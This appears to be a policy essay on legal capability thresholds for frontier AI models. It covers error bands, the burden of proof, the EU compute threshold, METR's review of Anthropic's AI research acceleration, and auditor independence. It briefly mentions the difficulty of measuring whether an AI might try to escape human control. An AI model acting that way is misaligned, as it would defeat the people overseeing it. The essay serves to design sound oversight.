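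A regulator can honestly return a verdict of "undecided", but the model will still be either on sale or off the market during the review, so the statute has to specify which duties apply in the meantime. A developer near the threshold gains from every delay if no duties apply, while the regulator has little reason to hurry if all of them do. Provisional duties are a compromise in which the developer follows only the cheaper rules while testing continues, and those duties end if the model turns out to be below the threshold.

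With the figures used above, the compromise performs well. Suppose provisional duties begin at a first reading of 56.7, and the regulator then completes five tests in total and compares their average with 60, with no further margin. A model at 62 escapes the full duties less than 2% of the time. A model at 58 still faces provisional duties 74% of the time, but permanent ones only about 1% of the time. Most of the burden of the precautionary rule is therefore reduced to a few weeks of lighter duties. A model one point from the threshold would still get the wrong final result about 13% of the time, which is probably tolerable because 59 and 61 are so close.

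These figures cover only random error, so some of the further testing should use a better set-up and different graders.

Without a final date, provisional duties could become permanent through neglect. The date also has to come early, because AI companies replace their leading models within months and a ruling would be of little use once a model's successor is on sale. If the tests aren't complete by the final date, the result will depend on which side has to prove its case.

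### A threshold of two and an estimate of 1.9

Anthropic faced a clearer numerical case in 2026, involving another threshold in its policy, for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect that overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI doing the research is the cause, rather than, say, more computing power. This threshold is a rate of progress, so it isn't a composite score either, but some of the evidence comes from one.

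In its May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found that the company's February report didn't adequately support that conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report, which METR was allowed to read and Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more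 informative than "less than two".

The public statement in effect compared the central estimate with the threshold and left out the band. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both conclusions are reasonable, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

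METR then spent eleven weeks examining the acceleration itself, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's composite Capabilities Index and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

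That interval contains 2, so the three rules give different answers. If the company acts on the estimate, the threshold isn't met, because 1.9 is below 2. If it must act unless the figure is clearly below 2, the threshold is met, because the interval reaches 2.8. If it must act only when the figure is clearly above 2, the threshold isn't met, because the interval starts at 1.5. If the uncertainty above 1.9 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is at least 2 is about 40%. A company that weighs the harm of each error by its probability should then treat the threshold as met if a missed trigger is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false one.

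The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also concerned tasks with clear answers. METR's baseline was growth from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's is the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much. A different baseline would give a different ratio, even with perfect data.

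Few outsiders can check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were still very uncertain about how to combine it.

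Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also argued that doubling the pace of progress is a bigger change than it sounds, because progress depends on computing power for experiments and training as well as research labor. In her simple model, AI would have to make researchers roughly four to nine times as productive to double the overall pace. The exact multiple is uncertain, but if she is roughly right, waiting to distinguish a speedup of 1.9 times from one of 2.0 would mean waiting through very large changes in how research is done.

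Four days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), based this finding on how fast the company was improving overall and on the models it expected to build, not on the performance of its current ones. The day before the filing, the company had written in its technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report was about a single model and the filing was about where the company expects its research to go.

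The words "or expect" let Anthropic act before the interval is entirely above 2. This is useful for a threshold about speed because a growth rate takes months to measure. The answer went from "not yet" to "met" in only about three months, so a ninety-day retest ordered in August would have finished at about the time it changed. But an expectation has no standard error, and the company has most of the information behind it. A court would find a statute that copied those words much harder to apply than one that compared a measured score with 60.

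## Who should bear the uncertainty, and who settles a disputed score?

The developer should probably bear the uncertainty it can reduce, such as uncertainty from weak elicitation, while the regulator should answer for errors in its own questions and grading. Someone with no stake in the result should settle disputes, but the outside testers of 2026 rarely had both full independence and full access to the models. A court could review how the graders reached a decision without regrading the work.

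### Who can reduce the doubt most cheaply

When a model's uncertainty band contains the threshold, someone bears the risk of a mistake whatever the law provides. If the duties apply, the risk falls on the developer and on customers who have to wait for the product. If the duties don't apply, it falls on the public, because the model's score may understate its capability. A mistake harms the regulator much less, but the regulator can take on part of the burden by paying for work that narrows the band.

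Lawyers often want a risk to fall on whoever can reduce it most cheaply, whom they call the cheapest cost avoider. For a capability score, that is usually the developer. Its staff know how to get good results from the model, and extra runs cost it less than they cost an outsider. It also knows whether the training data included test questions, what earlier versions could do, and how much the last month of work on the set-up raised the score. It is also fairer for the developer to bear the risk, because it earns the revenue from a release, while people harmed by a missed trigger may never have used the product.

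These arguments don't cover doubt about the grading, because the regulator chooses the questions, writes the answer key and trains the graders, and a developer can't make up for a strict grader by testing more. Suppose the threshold is 60 and a model scores 52. Random error could have lowered the score by 3 points, a better set-up might add 4, and the regulator's graders may have been up to 3 points too strict. If the developer bears all of this doubt, the range reaches 62 and the duties apply. If the regulator bears the doubt about its own graders, the range stops at 59 and the model is exempt. The regulator could still protect the public from its graders' mistakes by paying a second group to mark the same work.

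### How the burden changes what developers do

Whether a developer gains from more precise measurement depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt, as with the factory's mercury test. In the table below, the threshold is 60 and the law uses a one-sided 95% margin. The table shows one model with a true score of 57, which should be exempt, and another with a true score of 63, which should face the duties.

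| Standard error | Chance that the model at 57 is exempt, if doubt counts against the developer | Chance that the model at 63 escapes, if doubt excuses the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 91% | 9% |
| 2 points | 44% | 56% |
| 4 points | 19% | 81% |

If doubt counts against the developer, halving the standard error from 2 points to 1 doubles the weaker model's chance of exemption. If doubt excuses the developer, the stronger model's developer could raise the chance of exemption from 56% to 81% without lying, by choosing a smaller test or running it fewer times. Developers gain much less from an imprecise test when doubt counts against them, because a model at or above the threshold is then exempted at most 5% of the time, however large the standard error.

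The stricter rule doesn't encourage developers to improve their set-ups, though, because a weak set-up lowers the score without widening the ordinary error bar. A statute could give developers a reason to let the regulator try to improve them by adding a standard allowance for missed ability, say 5 points, and replacing it with evidence when there is some. If a model scores 53 with a standard error of 2, the one-sided margin puts the top of its range at 56.3 and the allowance raises that to 61.3, so the duties apply. If the regulator's own engineers then spend a month on the set-up and raise the score by only 1 point, that point replaces the allowance, the top of the range falls to 57.3, and the model is exempt.

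Any standard allowance for better scaffolds would be rough, since they have added anywhere from 0 to 46 points on particular tests. But assuming they would add nothing is also a guess, and it always favors the developer.

### Small developers and open-weight models

A small company has the best case against a strict burden. It may have no elicitation specialist, and a test costs it as much as it costs a large company. If it can afford only one run, it could also face duties that a richer company with an equally capable model avoids.

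A mistake can also have greater consequences for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the AI Act's documentation duties, but they lose this exemption if the model has systemic risk. Wrongly classifying such a model as having systemic risk would therefore remove the exemption as well as add new duties.

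Failing to detect that a model has crossed the threshold is worse for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall parameters that people have already downloaded. But once the model is released, any university can test it, so the regulator no longer depends on the developer for information. It would make sense to apply a strict burden of proof before an open release and to accept outside tests as evidence afterward.

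People who adapt someone else's model need a separate rule. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. That spares most small companies. But this rule would work badly with a capability score, because a modification that uses little computation might raise a model's score from 59 to 61. The law would have to decide whether the duties then fall on the original developer, the company that made the change, or neither.

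Publicly funded testing would answer much of the objection raised on behalf of small developers. If the regulator paid for the same number of official tests for every model, a company's budget would no longer affect the standard error of its score. Only close cases would need extra tests, and there were few of these in the trial of the proposed EU score.

The cost depends on which tests the regulator uses. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if a run costs more than $1,000 or takes a skilled person more than three days to set up and complete. Six tests at that limit would cost $6,000 and take 18 working days. But a low spending limit can widen the band by reducing the number of tasks. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 costs an average of $26.54 per task, so $1,000 would buy about 38 tasks, and the standard error of a 38-task test can be as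 high as 8 points.

Public funding moves the cost of the uncertainty to taxpayers, although a levy on the largest developers could move it back to the industry. The law would still need to limit the number of official tests, because a developer that pays nothing for a retest has an incentive to ask for another.

### How the EU handles doubt about computation

The EU's computation threshold already has a procedure for contested cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. In practice, this means passing 10²⁵ operations. Companies plan their computing before they train, so the guidelines expect them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures,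 and the method used.

The developer may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. It can try to show, using actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. Under the guidelines, the developer must produce the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Good safeguards don't count as grounds for an exception, because a capable model still poses systemic risks that its developer has to manage. The duties continue until the Commission tells the developer that it has accepted the arguments.

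Below 10²⁵ operations, the burden is roughly reversed. The Commission can designate a model on broader criteria, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, but until then the developer of an ordinary smaller model is free of the extra duties. After designation, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and its reasons must have arisen since the decision. A developer that failed to notify the Commission when required can face both designation and a fine.

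The guidelines also allow for measurement error. A developer can estimate computation by any method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. A developer that reports 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations could have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, over the threshold of 10²⁵, and one that reports 1.4 × 10²⁵ could have used as little as 0.98 × 10²⁵. The threshold falls within the 30% margin for any report between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10²⁵.

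Inside that range, the guidelines compare the estimate with the threshold, with no guard band on either side. The rule resembles the "constrained" simple acceptance that some laboratories use, in which the law limits the measurement error and the decision makes no further allowance for it. A developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations could in good faith estimate 0.95 × 10²⁵ and have no duty to notify, though it would have to keep monitoring its use of computation.

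A 30% error in computation can be comparable to a band of three points on a capability score, because capability usually rises slowly with computation. If a composite score rises steadily with the logarithm of computation, gaining 15 points for each tenfold increase, a 30% increase would add only about 1.7 points. The EU may therefore already accept about as much uncertainty near its threshold as a well-run capability test would produce.

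### What would carry over to a capability score

Some parts of this procedure would need rewriting for a capability score, but a few would work almost unchanged, including the duty to report methods, the Commission's power to designate and the rule that raising an argument doesn't suspend the duties.

| Step | For computation | For a capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Before training, from the planned total | After a preliminary score passes a lower warning level |
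| Report | Operations, method and uncertainty | Every official test, with its set-up and uncertainty |
| Rebuttal | Evidence that capability is lower than computation suggests | Evidence of an error in the test, or of what the model does outside it |
| Margin | 30% of the estimate | A number of points, with a list of the errors it covers |
| Reassessment of a designation | After six months | After a new official test |

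Rebuttal would change the most if benchmarks, rather than computation, triggered the duties. At present, a developer uses benchmark results to show that computation is a misleading measure of its model's ability. Under a benchmark trigger, the developer couldn't rebut a score with that same score. It would have to show that the answer key was wrong, a grader was too strict or the model had seen the questions. It might also offer other evidence of ability, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Hall*.

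A margin of 30% of the reported score would make little sense, since it would be 18 points at a score of 60. Six months is also a long time to wait for a reassessment.

The European Commission regards a model as the same model from its main training run onward, however much its developer later improves it. Its total training computation can only grow, so it can't fall back below a computation threshold. But a score can rise or fall after an update, so a statute based on scores would need to specify which changes require a new test.

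A capability score would fix some gaps in the present rule. When developers train a small model on a larger model's outputs, they can leave the larger model's training computation out of the count, so the small model can be very capable and still fall below the 10²⁵ threshold. The threshold may also cover too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had asked for one.

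### When the regulator gets a higher score

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator's result should prevail when it is substantially better. This gives a developer a good reason not to report a careless test, since a higher official score would replace it and might embarrass the company.

The law should define "substantially" as a number of points. If each side's score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the gap between them has a standard error of 2.8. On a one-sided 95% test, the authority's score would have to be at least 4.7 points higher to make chance an unlikely explanation. Without such a minimum, the law would in effect take the higher of two scores, and a model with a true score of 58 would reach a threshold of 60 about 29% of the time, instead of 16% with a single score. When the gap is below the minimum, the average of the two scores would be more accurate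 than either one.

The rule also covers only the methods the developer says it used. If a developer honestly reports a simple scaffold and the authority builds a much better one, the rule doesn't cover the resulting disagreement, which may be the most important kind. A statute could count the authority's score whenever the authority used tools that customers could also obtain. The developer should then be able to inspect the authority's set-up, in case the higher score came from leaked answers or a flaw in the grading software.

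### Companies, auditors and government testers

Company staff know the model best, but they work for the party that gains from a low score. The evidence on self-assessment so far comes mainly from safety tests. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and the results are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that companies also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to report these as choices. A fixed composite with a set number of official tests would remove some of that freedom.

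*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how California's 2025 law relies on companies to assess themselves. They design their own risk practices and publish the evidence, and public bodies have the power to verify it. This works best if those bodies can repeat a company's test instead of only reading about it.

Accredited auditors are another option. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But a company could hire whichever auditor gives it the result it wants. If different auditors' scores for the same model have a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer that can choose the lowest of three scores gets one that is about 1.7 points too low on average, or about 3 points too low with ten to choose from, even if every auditor is honest.

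More than 100 researchers and leaders of testing organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside testers who work inside AI companies. They ask that no AI company own or govern a tester, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. They also want testers to be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and to keep their funding after an unflattering report.

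The last condition may matter most for a legal threshold. An auditor on a flat fee still has a reason to report 59 instead of 61 if the company chooses next year's auditor. A regulator could remove that reason by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy. Many of the letter's signatories run or work for testing organizations and would benefit from more demand for testing, but these conditions would also restrict their business.

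Access is still a problem. Outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). That leaves little time for elicitation and no view of earlier versions that may have behaved differently. Apollo has an interest in the matter because its business is testing models and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is one of the designers of the proposed EU composite. It demands access equal to that of a company's own senior staff, as does the much wider group that signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

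OpenAI took a step in this direction on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. A legal trigger couldn't rely on a voluntary arrangement like this, because the company could presumably decide how much further to go.

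Testers also move between the organizations involved. According to the California report's list of contributors, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third a state agency. Such moves are normal in a small field and don't imply that anyone's work was biased. But a conflict-of-interest rule that covers only current pay wouldn't address the influence of a possible future job.

Auditors also need a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of verification is premature because companies rarely make standardized claims about risk and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Her objection applies less to a composite score, because an auditor can check the claim "This model scored 58 on these tests with this set-up" even if people disagree about what the 58 means.

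A government tester has no product to sell and can have legal powers that an auditor lacks. Martino Lena notes that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But governments have their own interests. A government may want its country's leading company to succeed, or may use the model itself. An agency under political pressure may prefer to find that a model has crossed the threshold. A government tester with too few staff would also have to hire the same outside evaluators, whose methods the Commission expects to be inconsistent at first.

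An independent finding has little effect by itself. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Only one case led to binding action by policymakers. The study counted only responses that companies documented publicly and attributed to the finding, so it may have missed some quiet fixes. A legal trigger would give a tester's result a consequence, but it would also increase the pressure on the tester.

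It would probably work best for the regulator, or auditors it assigns, to run the tests and mark the answers, while the developer provides access and technical help. A panel of experts could then decide only the few marks that the initial graders dispute.

### The panel that would have verified AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Under the deal, which Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, the panel's verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

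The expert panel replaced an earlier test for AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts reports that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but a company could presumably earn that much from a system with obvious gaps in its abilities. The panel could in principle consider the abilities themselves, but Microsoft's announcement didn't say who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or whether either company could appeal.

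The arrangement appears to have lasted only six months. In February 2026, the two companies said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended deal in which the revenue share continues through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison infers that the clause is no longer in force. That seems right for the payments and likely for the rest, though neither company has published the full contract.

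Two well-advised companies thus replaced an expert judgment with a date and a spending cap. Microsoft said the changes were meant to make the partnership simpler and more predictable. A legislature could also avoid relying on expert judgment for some duties, for example by requiring every large developer to have an annual security audit whatever its models score. It can't do this for duties meant only for the most capable models.

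The panel also depended on a declaration by OpenAI, which stood to gain because a declaration would end payments. Under a legal trigger, a declaration would bring duties, so a developer would have a reason not to make one, and the panel might never meet. Someone else would need the power to start the process. Microsoft would have had a strong interest in challenging a weak declaration under the contract, but nobody would have a comparable role on the public's behalf unless the law gave it to a regulator.

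### What a court would review

Judges don't usually regrade technical work. EU courts have traditionally left complex technical assessments to the Commission unless it made a manifest error or broke procedural rules, and US courts ask whether an agency acted arbitrarily. A judge is no better than a trained grader at deciding whether a voice sounds natural, but can check whether the grader applied a rule set before the test.

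A court can settle a disputed score only if the grading criteria are published. If the rule requires eight correct drawings of an eight-legged horse in ten attempts, a court can look at the drawings and count the correct ones.

A court also needs the graders' reasons, written when they made the decision. The EU procedure is a useful model. Before the Commission rejects a developer's arguments, it sends the developer a draft decision, lets it respond and gives it access to the case file, subject to confidentiality. The final decision includes reasons. The Commission commits to this procedure in guidelines that aren't binding on developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

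A developer needs access to the file to find errors in the answer key, but it could then train its next model on the test questions. The regulator could release the disputed questions and then retire them. If a test has too few questions to lose those, an independent expert could examine them in confidence on the developer's behalf.

A court can also check whether graders treated different models consistently. Suppose graders gave one company's model a point in March despite a two-second pause in conversation, then in June denied another company's model the point for the same pause. The second developer would have a good case even if each decision was reasonable on its own. The regulator has to keep the recordings so that such comparisons are possible.

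A right to a second grading would settle many disputes faster than a lawsuit, but its design affects who benefits. In the table below, the threshold is 60, all the error comes from grading, and each independent grading has a standard error of 2 points. The developer asks for a second grading whenever the first goes against it.

| Rule | Model at 62 escapes | Model at 58 wrongly faces duties |
|---|---|---|
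| One grading | 16% | 16% |
| The developer may ask for a second, which replaces the first | 29% | 3% |
| The developer may ask for a second, and the average counts | 19% | 5% |
| Every model gets two gradings, and the average counts | 8% | 8% |

If only the developer can appeal and the new score replaces the old one, false triggers nearly disappear but missed triggers almost double. Grading every model twice reduces both errors. The regulator could save money by limiting the second grading to scores near the threshold, as long as it covered scores both above and below. The second graders shouldn't know the first result or who asked for the review.

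People outside the company may also have evidence that a score is too low. A user, for example, may have seen the model do something it failed to do in the test. Outsiders would rarely have standing to sue over one model's score, but the EU offers another route. Its scientific panel can issue a qualified alert, which can lead the Commission to designate a model that the ordinary threshold missed.
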